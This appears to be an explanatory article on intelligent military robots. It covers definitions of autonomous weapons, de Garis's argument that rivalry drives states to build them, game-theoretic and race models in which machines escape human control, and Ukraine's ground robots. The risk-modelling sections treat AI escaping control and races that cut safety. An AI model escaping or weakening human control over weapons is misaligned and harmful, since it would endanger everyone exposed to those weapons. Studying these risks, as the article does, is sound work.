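# Intelligent soldier robots: why states build them, and the risks of escalation and loss of human control

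## What counts as an intelligent military robot

An intelligent soldier robot is a robot that does a soldier's work and chooses many of its own actions. The phrase comes from Hugo de Garis, a researcher who set out in the 1990s to build artificial brains and expected military rivalry to drive their growth. The work may be shooting, scouting, guarding a perimeter, clearing mines or carrying ammunition, and the robot may fly, swim, roll or walk. Most military robots still depend on a human operator who controls them by radio. Armed forces are now automating parts of the operator's job, starting with steering, then finding targets and, in some cases, choosing them.

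Supporters of intelligent military robots expect them to react faster than people, keep working when an enemy jams the radio link, and spare soldiers' lives. Critics fear loss of control, which means that the people responsible for a system can no longer direct, correct or stop it. They also fear escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. The two camps often mean different machines when they argue about "autonomous weapons". International forums have no agreed definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress.

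### How a robot senses, decides and acts

A robot senses, interprets, decides and acts, often repeating this cycle many times a second. "Decides" means only that software computes which of several possible actions to take, and doesn't imply that the machine has wishes or judgement. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019), which promotes the laws of war, similarly describes autonomous robots as systems that operate without human intervention, based on interaction with their environment.

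A robot's sensors produce numbers. A camera measures the brightness of each pixel, a radar measures the distance and speed of whatever reflects its pulses, and an accelerometer measures the robot's motion.

Interpretation turns those numbers into a description of the scene. Modern drones usually do this with a deep neural network, a program with many layers of adjustable weights. Engineers train the network on labelled images, changing the weights until its outputs match the labels. For each new video frame, the network draws a box around every object it detects and gives the object a label and a score between 0 and 1. If the output is "tank, 0.8" and the engineers have set the threshold at 0.7, the software treats the object as a tank. With a lower threshold, the software detects more of the real tanks but also mistakes more tractors for tanks. A tracking program links the boxes from frame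 to frame and estimates where the object is heading.

Several kinds of software can make the decision. The simplest is a list of rules, such as firing if an object is approaching the ship above a certain speed and sends no friendly identification signal. A planner compares many possible routes by scoring each for time, fuel and exposure to enemy fire. A learned policy comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in simulation, receives a numerical reward for good results, and gradually favours the actions that earned it. A language model, a network trained to predict text, can turn a spoken order into a list of steps. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), separates reactive systems, which go straight from a sensor reading to a response, from deliberative systems, which keep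 a model of their surroundings and compare plans against it.

The last step is action. A controller compares the robot's actual position with the intended one and corrects the motors, and on an armed robot a command may also release the weapon. Most of this relies on ordinary control mathematics, although many legged robots use learned policies to keep their balance. A weapon can use a sophisticated neural network to interpret images but only a few simple rules to decide when to fire.

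### Three meanings of "artificial brain"

An artificial brain is the computing system that perceives and decides for a robot, whether or not the system copies a biological brain. Writers have used the term for three different technologies.

De Garis meant evolved neural circuits. In his method, a computer generates many random circuits, scores each one on a task, keeps the best, mixes and mutates them, and repeats this over many generations. He worked in Japan on special hardware that would speed up this evolution, and he planned to join thousands of the resulting circuits into a brain for a robot kitten. Engineers now usually train large networks by calculating how each weight contributes to the error and adjusting all the weights together, rather than by evolution.

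Neuromorphic chips, such as Intel's Loihi and IBM's TrueNorth, copy some of the brain's physical organisation. Their artificial neurons send brief pulses only when there is something to signal, and memory sits close to the circuits that calculate, so the chip uses little energy moving data. Low power use is attractive for a small drone with a small battery, but it does not improve the drone's ability to interpret what it sees.

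The third meaning covers deep networks and language models that run on conventional processors. These models account for most of the recent progress in robots. Some newer robots use a single model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movement commands. Militaries have so far used frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, mainly in offices and headquarters. As of April 2026, the US Department of Defense was not publicly known to have put one in an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

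Many weapons that already fire without a human command have no artificial brain in any of these senses. Air-defence systems with autonomous modes, for example, generally run simple, rule-based control software, as a text on the website of the human rights group Derechos points out.

### Autonomy and intelligence

Autonomy is what a machine may do without human approval, and intelligence is how well it handles situations its designers did not foresee. In weapons, the two often do not increase together, although people tend to assume that they do.

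Autonomy and intelligence are separate properties. A landmine is fully autonomous in its use of force, because once a soldier has armed it, nobody approves the explosion, which may come years later. Yet it has no intelligence, since its fuse responds to weight and cannot distinguish an infantryman from a farmer. An image-analysis program that can recognise a half-hidden vehicle under camouflage absent from its training data has considerable intelligence, but if it can only draw a box on an analyst's screen, it has no authority to use force.

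Autonomy has three independent dimensions, according to an essay in War on the Rocks, a defence policy outlet: the command relationship between human and machine, the complexity of the machine, and the type of decision the machine takes over. The type of decision deserves more attention than it usually gets. A drone that navigates by itself but waits for permission to shoot is autonomous only in flight, and a headline about an "autonomous drone" leaves out what most readers care about, which is whether it can shoot without permission.

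Specialists classify human control over these machines by whether a person is in, on or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015) explains that the machine does part of the task, then stops and waits. With a human on the loop, the machine does not wait, but a person can watch and stop it. With a human out of the loop, no one approves the attacks or watches the machine to stop it if needed. None of these arrangements guarantees meaningful human control, which also requires that the person understands the situation, can change the outcome and is accountable for it.

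A system that can tell a tractor from a tank is better than one that cannot, but greater intelligence does not necessarily make autonomy safer. A mine is indiscriminate, but people know what sets it off. The ICRC (2021) argued that machine learning adds a new kind of unpredictability, because people find it extremely difficult to understand how such a system reaches its output and so to predict what it will do.

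### The American and Red Cross definitions

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) contains the most influential national definitions, which are based on the operator's role, not on how advanced the technology is. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists the directive for an update.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". Engaging a target means using force against it. The 2012 edition had "human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported at the time. The 2023 edition drops "human", but its glossary defines an operator as a person, so the meaning barely changes.

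The Pentagon counts operator-supervised autonomous weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon. They are designed to let an operator step in and end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The Congressional Research Service equates autonomous weapons with "out of the loop" and supervised ones with "on the loop", a convenient shorthand that can obscure the Pentagon's classification.

A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may automatically find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, prioritize the selected ones, time the shot and steer itself to impact, as long as the operator still chooses the targets.

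A particular formation of enemy tanks or flight of aircraft counts as a "specific target group", but a general class of targets, such as a model of tank, does not. An operator who orders a weapon to destroy "those six tanks on the ridge" has therefore selected the targets, whereas an order to destroy any tank of a given model in the valley leaves the selection to the machine.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention. After a person activates it, the weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a generalised "target profile", such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The user therefore cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when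 or where (ICRC, 2026). The organisation's 2021 paper describes autonomous weapons as weapons that fire themselves, and offers a practical test of whether a person chooses the specific target.

The Red Cross definition does not require AI. It excludes autonomous navigation, homing on a target that a person has already chosen, and decision-support systems (software that proposes targets, plans or assessments to human decision-makers).

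### Six machines under the two definitions

| Machine | U.S. Department of Defense | ICRC |
|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Outside the directive | Autonomous |
| Ship's automatic gun against missiles | Operator-supervised autonomous | Autonomous |
| Loitering munition | Semi-autonomous if an operator picks the target; autonomous if it hunts for a type of target | Autonomous only if it hunts for a type of target |
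| Drone that locks on after jamming | Semi-autonomous if the operator had already chosen; otherwise autonomous | Autonomous only if the operator had not chosen |
| Language model that ranks targets | Outside the directive | Outside the definition |
| Armed humanoid | Depends on who picks the targets | Depends on who picks the targets |

Landmines are the clearest case of disagreement. The Red Cross treats them as crude autonomous weapons, because the victim sets off the mine and the soldier who laid it does not know who that will be. The Pentagon's directive excludes mines by name. This is a choice about the policy's scope and does not follow from its definition, since a mine attacks without further intervention by an operator.

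The ship's gun is an autonomous weapon by either definition. Its radar picks up an incoming missile, its computer works out the path, and the gun fires if the missile's speed and direction fit the profile. The crew can switch it off. Navies have relied on such guns for decades, so anyone who proposes to ban all autonomous weapons has to say whether the ban would cover them.

A loitering munition circles over an area until a target appears, then dives into it and explodes. The term covers weapons with different degrees of autonomy. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the Israeli Harpy, which from the early 1990s could detect and destroy enemy radar transmitters, as arguably autonomous under the American definition. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 were semi-autonomous because the operator selected the target and flew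 the weapon until the final dive, although it could chase that target after losing contact with the operator.

Nobody outside the armed forces concerned can say with confidence which description fits some munitions. A 2021 United Nations report described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya, among them the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone. Some analysts concluded that the Kargu-2 had attacked convoys and retreating fighters with no data link to an operator. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a person carries out the drone's strike missions. It is equally unclear which description fits Russia's V2U drone. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, contains both the statement that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and the statement that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in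 Ukraine. Both statements can be right only if the paper uses "fully autonomous" in two different senses.

Whether a jammed drone counts as autonomous depends on whether the target was chosen before or after the link was lost. Suppose a pilot marks a truck on the screen, jamming then cuts the link, and the drone's software locks on to that truck and follows it to impact. Because the pilot chose the target, the drone is semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition and not autonomous under the Red Cross's. If the jamming comes first and the drone then searches the road for anything that looks like a truck, it selects its own target and is autonomous under both definitions, although its airframe, camera and software may be identical. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, which struck airfields deep inside Russia, operators picked the final target groups on their screens, according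 to Just Security, although the drones could correct their course after losing the signal and could identify and prioritise targets themselves.

The Pentagon and the Red Cross also disagree, less visibly, about weapons fired at a group. Suppose an officer selects a formation of ten tanks and launches munitions whose sensors determine which of the ten to hit. The Pentagon's definition makes this semi-autonomous, because the officer selected a specific group. On the Red Cross test it looks autonomous, because nobody chose the specific tank and a match with a general profile triggered the strike. The Red Cross lists sensor-fused munitions, which scan the ground beneath them for vehicles, among the autonomous weapons already in use.

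The American category is also hard to apply when the target group moves. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, but by the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive sets no limit of time or distance, so it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If they may, approval to strike one group becomes permission to strike any tank in the area, which the definition was supposed to rule out.

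A language model that ranks targets for an officer falls outside both definitions because it is not a weapon and somebody else gives the order. The CSIS paper objects to this exclusion. It proposes to count as an autonomous weapon any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that commands other weapons. The argument is persuasive for software that assigns drones to targets and launches them, because that software makes the decision to strike and it would be odd to regulate only the drone. It is weaker for the ranking model, because an officer's approval of each strike is a further human intervention. The paper also proposes to cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That would include the ranking model and might include software that schedules fuel deliveries.

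Ranking software falls outside the definition but still matters, because if an officer approves the top name on every list within seconds, the software has in practice selected the target. The boundary can also change. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved targeting doctrine that describes future systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Software that informs such decisions is also common. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a congressional watchdog's survey of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, which included tools for identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical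 decisions. Three of the ten officials surveyed did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their project after deployment.

The armed humanoid comes closest to what de Garis had in mind, but its human shape has no bearing on either definition. If a soldier in a bunker picks every target through the robot's cameras, it is not an autonomous weapon. It becomes one if its orders are to clear a building and shoot anyone carrying a rifle, because "anyone carrying a rifle" is a class of targets and no person has selected the individual. An unarmed humanoid that carries stretchers falls outside both definitions but is still an intelligent soldier robot.

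### Why a weapon able to act alone may count as semi-autonomous

Under the American definitions, an autonomous weapon *can* select and engage targets alone, while a semi-autonomous weapon is *intended* to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The first definition is based on ability and the second on policy, so a drone that has all the software it needs to attack alone, but is under standing orders that an operator must approve each shot, appears to satisfy both.

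In practice, whether a weapon needs senior review under the directive depends largely on how it is intended to work. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs the same senior approval as any other autonomous weapon, unless it is for certain defensive or non-lethal uses. A semi-autonomous weapon with no mode intended to work autonomously is exempt from that review, even if its software could run it autonomously once somebody removed the restriction.

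The Altius drones made by Anduril, an American defence company, can recognise and track targets and coordinate with one another. The company has marketed them as having an operator on the loop, which would make them supervised autonomous weapons. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on each target, which puts the operator in the loop. Just Security concludes that a potentially autonomous weapon is reportedly used as a semi-autonomous one.

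Commanders have good reasons to give a weapon less autonomy than it is technically capable of. The software may misread an unfamiliar scene, an enemy may hack or deceive it, and the officer who ordered the attack still has to comply with the laws of war. Manufacturers' labels are a poor guide to how autonomously a weapon will be used, since companies tend to choose terms that will win contracts. US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, but it requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service states that this does not mean a human in the loop. A person who studies the situation and decides to launch an autonomous weapon may already have exercised the required judgement.

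A limit that exists only in policy can be removed quickly. Many remote-controlled weapons can already find and track targets by themselves, and the ICRC warned in 2021 that a software upgrade, or just a change of doctrine, would let them fire by themselves too. Its example was the remote-controlled sentry guns that guard some borders and military bases. These guns selected human targets automatically, but as far as the ICRC knew, a person still had to authorise each use of force. Commercial developers were already offering versions that did not need authorisation.

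## The argument that military rivalry forces states to build soldier robots

De Garis argued that rival states will keep building smarter soldier robots even if many of their own citizens object, because no defence ministry can risk letting the other side lead. He called this "military momentum". He made an early version of the argument in *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), an essay he wrote in 1989. He predicted there that military powers would refuse to stop developing "artilects", his word for artificial intellects far superior to human ones, in case the "other side" built smarter "soldier robots".

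The essay named no countries, but by the time he drafted his book *The Artilect War* (2001), he had the United States and China in mind. In a 2008 paper, also titled *The Artilect War*, he summarised the argument in a few lines, writing that the two countries' ministries of defence "cannot afford to allow the other to get ahead".

### De Garis's machines and forecasts

De Garis was born in Sydney in 1947, studied mathematics and physics, worked in the computer industry and returned to university at 40 for a doctorate in AI. In Japan he designed the CAM-Brain Machine, specialized hardware for evolving circuits, which the American engineer Michael Korkin built. In a few seconds, the machine could try tens of thousands of candidates and produce a module of up to about 1,000 artificial neurons. Its memory could hold 64,000 modules, which people would have to connect by hand.

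In a profile titled *Hugo de Garis*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel admired the machine but saw a serious limit. The user had to specify exactly which output the circuit should give for each input. That works for detecting a moving line, but much less well for learning to deal with other minds.

In 1993 de Garis announced that he would build an artificial brain of a billion neurons by 2001. In 2001 his machine could handle 75 million, and he admitted that he had no artificial brain to show. His Brussels laboratory, Starlab, went bankrupt the same year, according to Wikipedia's article *Hugo de Garis*. He later moved to China and received a grant of 3 million yuan, about $436,000. *The China Brain Project* (de Garis, Goertzel and Xiaoxi, 2010) describes a plan to evolve tens of thousands of modules between 2008 and 2011. De Garis retired in late 2010.

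| Forecast made by 2001 | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-like computers earn hundreds of trillions of dollars a year | 2011–2021 | Failed; the whole world economy produces less |
| Millions of homes have talking robots that clean, teach and babysit | About 2011 | Failed; only simple robot vacuum cleaners sold in such numbers |
| Memory chips store one bit on each atom | About 2020 | Failed outside laboratories |
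| Talking machines improve every few years and public unease grows | From the 2010s | Held, though mostly as software and not as household robots |
| The US and China become rivals in military AI | About 2021 | Held |

The forecast about earnings comes from de Garis's essay *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001). Goertzel found de Garis's political predictions much less convincing than his science. So far the political predictions have been more accurate than the scientific ones, at least on the rivalry between the United States and China.

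Goertzel was thinking mainly of another of de Garis's predictions, which is too early to check. De Garis expected a war late this century between people who want to build artilects and people who want to stop them, and he expected it to kill billions. He got that number by extending a curve from the Napoleonic Wars (1 million dead) through the two world wars (20 million, then 50 to 100 million). Three data points are very few for such a forecast, and no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the curve predicts. The argument about soldier robots does not depend on this forecast.

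### Five premises

De Garis wrote the argument as a story about two governments. As a chain of premises it looks like this:

1. More intelligent machines win battles.
2. A state cannot verify that its rival has stopped improving them.
3. Falling behind is intolerable.
4. Improvement has no natural stopping point.
5. Very complex machines become unpredictable.

If the first four claims are true, both states keep building. Unpredictability makes the result dangerous. De Garis added that the military would be the last to stop. Public pressure might halt work on household robots, but governments would protect weapons laboratories and make them more secret. Alarmed researchers would resign, leaving the enthusiasts in charge.

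People still make the same argument about AI in general. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, opposed a halt to work on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). It pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion and warned that a unilateral halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (cited in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026).

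De Garis argued that intelligence wins battles, citing a history of better weapons such as iron swords against bronze ones and the atomic bomb against TNT. He claimed only that the winner often had superior technology, and there are clear exceptions, such as the Vietnam War, which the American side lost despite having far better equipment. Machine intelligence helps most when a force has too few people to monitor everything, for instance when one operator has to watch 40 drones, but it cannot replace missing ammunition. A defence ministry may still worry about a rival's intelligent weapons without being certain that they would win a war.

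The claim that restraint cannot be verified is close to true for permission to fire, since a drone that waits for an operator and one that does not may differ only in software. The claim is too strong for whole robot forces, which need factories, bases and exercises that a rival can watch. Even so, inspection cannot guarantee future restraint, because leaders who sincerely want peace cannot bind their successors, as the political scientist Robert Jervis noted in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The race itself also creates some of the secrecy that hinders verification, a point that *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes about superintelligence.

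The argument assumes that a state cannot tolerate falling behind its rival. Americans disagreed about this in the debate over the hydrogen bomb. Supporters of a crash programme thought catastrophe "all but certain" if the Russians got the bomb first, while opponents, as Jervis recounts, believed that the American margin of safety was large enough to survive a Russian lead. The danger of a rival's lead depends on what the rival can do with it. In Jervis's view, a state that can retaliate with nuclear weapons after any attack has no purely military reason to match each increase in a rival's arms. The assumption is therefore weakest for the two countries de Garis chose, unless smarter machines could find and destroy the other side's nuclear forces. It is much stronger for a small state with a hostile neighbour and no nuclear weapons.

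In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) similarly question whether the winner of a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could completely dominate the losers. AGI means AI with broad abilities like a person's.

Budgets limit how far states can improve soldier robots, even if physics would allow machines trillions of times more capable than a brain, as de Garis thought. At some point, spending another million dollars on ammunition adds more security than spending it on software, and more intelligence stops helping a robot clear mines. Rivalry can push states past that point, because each compares its machines with its rival's latest model instead of with what the job requires. The US expanded its nuclear arsenal past a sensible stopping point. Jervis calculated that deterring a direct attack cost less than 1 percent of national output, and most of that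 went to redundant systems.

**Complex machines become unpredictable.** De Garis based this claim on his own work evolving circuits, which he usually did not try to understand. He wrote that an engineer might trace one module step by step, but that this would be tedious and would not help in designing the next. He concluded that people could test a very intelligent machine but never predict its behavior from its structure, and that the tests might be dangerous.

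De Garis was wrong to expect evolution to become the main method for building artificial brains, but his reasoning carries over to trained neural networks, because nobody designs their internal workings either. His argument is weakest where he infers that unpredictable machines will be uncontrollable. Nobody can predict a strong chess program's next move, yet it has never done anything except play chess. De Garis expected early artificial brains to behave predictably in broad terms, so his warning applies to machines of about human intelligence and above.

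Generals do not want a weapon that may attack its own side. If defence ministries believed that smarter soldier robots would escape their control, they would have a reason to stop building them, and military rivalry alone would no longer determine whether states built them.

### The choice as a game

A simple game shows how much states must fear robots escaping human control before they would choose not to build them. Two states, A and B, each decide whether to build intelligent soldier robots without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs are arbitrary, but their order follows de Garis, with leading as the best outcome and falling behind as the worst. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

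| | B abstains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A abstains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the machines never escape human control, each state does better by building them, whether or not the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other abstains, and 2 instead of 1 if the other builds. Both therefore build and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had abstained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

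Now suppose that each builder's machines escape control with probability p, independently of the other's. If any escape, both states lose everything, and each gets −10 instead of its payoff in the table.

- **If the rival abstains**, building yields 4(1 − p) − 10p, which is 4 − 14p. Abstaining yields 3. Building is better when p is below 1/14, about 7.1 percent.
- **If the rival builds**, building yields 2(1 − p)² − 10[1 − (1 − p)²], because either state's machines might escape. Abstaining yields (1 − p) − 10p. The first exceeds the second by (1 − p)(1 − 12p), so building is better when p is below 1/12, about 8.3 percent.

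| p | Rival abstains: build or abstain | Rival builds: build or abstain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 or 3 | 2 or 1 | Both build |
| 5% | 3.30 or 3 | 0.83 or 0.45 | Both build |
| 7.7% (1/13) | 2.92 or 3 | 0.22 or 0.15 | Either both build or both abstain |
| 10% | 2.60 or 3 | −0.28 or −0.10 | Both abstain |

Below 1/14, building is the better choice whatever the rival does. The 5 percent row is the worst case for de Garis's two ministries. Each sensibly builds and receives 0.83, but would have received 3 if neither had built.

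Between 1/14 and 1/12, each state wants to do whatever the other does. It is stable for both to build or for both to abstain, since neither state gains by switching alone, and which outcome occurs depends on whether they trust each other. At 1/13, a government should build only if it thinks its rival is more than 52 percent likely to build. Above 1/12, each state does better by abstaining whatever its rival does, so rivalry no longer pushes states to build.

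Each government chooses according to its belief about p, which may be wrong. If one government puts the risk at 5 percent and the other at 10, the first builds and the second abstains, whatever each expects of the other, and the more cautious state is still exposed to the danger. Knowing that a disaster would hit everyone does not make either government more cautious. The two thresholds would be the same if an escape ruined only the state that built the machine, because each government counts only its own losses.

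The thresholds depend heavily on how bad an escape would be. If the payoff after an escape is −L, they become 1/(L + 4) and 1/(L + 2). With L at 100, both are just under 1 percent. With L at zero, meaning that an escape only wipes out whatever each side had gained, they rise to 1/4 and 1/2. Today's armed drones are nearer to the case where L is zero, since a malfunctioning drone may kill people but will not destroy two countries. A ministry can therefore rationally accept a fairly high failure rate. The danger is that it will continue to accept such a rate as the machines become more capable and L grows.

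### The security dilemma

In the game, a state that builds alone gains something, so aggression could explain the race, but fear alone is enough to explain it. Jervis calls the problem the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any rival's colonies. Germany therefore had reason to feel threatened even if Britain meant no harm.

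Jervis compared this to a hunt in which several men can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a rabbit. They all prefer the stag, but a man who suspects that another will leave goes after a rabbit himself, so if they all suspect each other, they all leave. The soldier-robot game has this structure when p is between 1/14 and 1/12.

A government may not notice that mutual restraint is possible. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared the results if Britain built a line, if Russia did, and if both did, and recommended that Britain build, but never considered the case in which neither country built one.

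Jervis argues that states are more likely to cooperate when being exploited harms them less. In the game, likewise, if the payoff for abstaining alone rises from 1 to 1.5, a state should stop answering its rival's robots with its own once p exceeds 1/24 (about 4 percent) rather than 1/12. A state that can survive a period of inferiority also has time to find out what its rival is really doing.

The other way out of the security dilemma is to build weapons that can defend but not attack. Jervis thought that a clear distinction between the two would come close to abolishing the dilemma, although diplomats between the world wars spent much of their time trying to agree on one and failed. Mobility is a useful test. A sentry gun fixed to a border post cannot be used to invade, while a long-range drone swarm can, even if its owner intends only to defend. Many soldier robots fall in between, because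 weapons that defend can also support an attack. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft weapons, and a robot that guards a perimeter can also guard captured ground.

### Formal models of an AI race

States that race can also neglect safety, which the simple game leaves out because it treats p as fixed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models safety as a choice. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A parameter e measures enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

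If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by about ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where s is the safety level and e is the enmity between teams. With n teams, the same cut brings an expected loss of about ε/n, which is the added risk of disaster multiplied by the team's original chance of winning. The expected gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en). If that number exceeds 1, teams choose full safety. When μ = 1, two bitter enemies choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, the chance is 80 percent. With two teams and half the enmity, it is zero.

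More information can increase the risk of disaster. The risk calculated from the formulas is 67 percent whether each of the two enemies learns only its own capabilities or also its rival's. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind takes fewer precautions. Spying on a rival's progress may therefore do harm even where verifying its restraint would help.

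There are many competitors, at least in civilian research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

The 2013 model fits soldier robots badly. Its race has a finish line, whereas armies replace their weapons year after year and no single robot ends the contest. In the model, a disaster is also never worse for a team than losing to a hated rival, which makes gambling look attractive. *To regulate or not* (2019) uses many rounds of development instead, in which careful developers spend more and move more slowly than careless ones. Only the careless developers are in danger, which suits a robot that shoots its own side better than one that threatens everybody.

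In the model by Roussel and colleagues, disaster can be worse than defeat. Two states each choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause, and if a racing state wins, the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, the model produces the same three zones as the simple game. Both states race if the harm from losing control is less than about 1.6 times the value of winning, and both pause if it is more than about 8.9 times that value. Between these limits, both racing and both pausing are stable outcomes. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the limits to about 0.8 and 2.2. When one state is well ahead, another possible outcome is that the leader pauses while the weaker state races to catch up.

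Roussel and colleagues base their 15 percent partly on surveys of AI researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of extremely bad outcomes. That risk would be high enough to make abstaining the dominant strategy in the simple game, but the researchers were estimating the danger of advanced AI in general, and a ministry buying drones may reasonably use a lower number. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, and point to the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. But signing a declaration requires little of a government, and two of the co-authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions.

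All these models treat a state as one decision-maker, but De Garis wrote about ministries of defence, which have their own interests. A programme that leaves the country worse off may still bring money and staff to the ministry that runs it, and a government facing an election may care little about a risk 20 years away.

### Is it an arms race, and can states abstain?

The term "arms race" suits a product that only militaries want, such as a battleship, but machine intelligence is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity. The software that finds a tank in a video can also find a tumour in a scan. A state that comes second can still benefit from the leader's discoveries, so falling behind is less harmful than the argument requires. Governments also want military robots for reasons largely unrelated to a rival's robots, such as a shortage of recruits.

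This objection weakens the claim that rivalry forces states to build soldier robots, but it does not make the robots less likely to appear. De Garis expected military laboratories to lead and companies to follow, but companies now build the most capable models. If two ministries agreed to stop, the technology for soldier robots would still improve every year. States would have to refuse to put available software into weapons, which takes more discipline than not inventing it.

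States have shown such discipline with some useful weapons. Jervis names the Washington naval agreements of the 1920s, which capped battleships, and the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles, though he stresses that such agreements are rare. The naval limits lasted over a decade, until Japan left the system in the 1930s, and the missile treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States left it in 2002. Both treaties covered large objects that a rival could count.

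Biological weapons are a harder test of the argument because they are easy to hide. The United States gave them up on its own in 1969. The Soviet Union signed a ban three years later and then secretly expanded its programme, as de Garis's "other guy" would. The Americans fell behind for two decades but suffered no visible harm, largely because they still had nuclear weapons.

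## What military robots can do today

Ground robots carry supplies to Ukrainian soldiers every day, and some fight. People drive nearly all of them by remote control, so the robots choose few of their own actions. Some small attack drones are more autonomous and can finish an attack after losing contact with the pilot. The humanoid robots that most resemble de Garis's soldier robots are still prototypes and have trouble staying upright.

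### Ukraine's ground robots

Ukrainian forces completed 31,398 ground-robot missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The monthly figures in 24 Канал's *Украинские военные установили рекорд по применению НРК* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, add up to about 171,000 missions in ten months. Monthly growth slowed from 26 percent in August to 10 percent in October.

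The vast majority of missions are supply runs. Robots haul loads of 200 to 300 kg under fire on routes where Russian drones now destroy ordinary trucks, according to *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026). They also evacuate the wounded, scout, lay and clear mines, launch drones and attack. *Defence Forces complete over 100,000 missions using ground drones* (2026) reports that by August the defence ministry had signed contracts for more than 22,000 robots, nearly twice as many as in all of 2025.

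These totals are good evidence of how much the robots are used, but not of how well they perform. Units earn points for each confirmed mission and can spend them on equipment, so part of the growth may come from more diligent record-keeping. The totals also don't show how many robots set off but never arrived. The Artan special operations unit reported that its robots had rescued 45 soldiers and delivered more than 41 tonnes of supplies in the summer of 2026. But LondonLovesBusiness' *The machines taking the bullets* (2026) points out that the unit did not disclose how many vehicles it used or how many journeys they made.

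Military robots are used for transport much more often than for combat. In *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit*, Tucha (2026) interviewed Mykola Zinkevych, the commander of one of the specialised strike units. In nine months, his unit carried out more than 60 assault and special operations with robots, and 103 sabotage missions behind Russian lines. The unit also claims to have saved 6,000 lives, but that number counts all the soldiers it would otherwise have sent, many of whom would presumably have survived. Zinkevych said that destroying a dugout takes either up to eight soldiers or two robots that blow themselves up.

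Zinkevych's best-known robot, armed with a machine gun, held a front-line position for 45 days in 2025. People controlled it remotely and serviced and reloaded it every 48 hours (Kirichenko, 2026, *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*).

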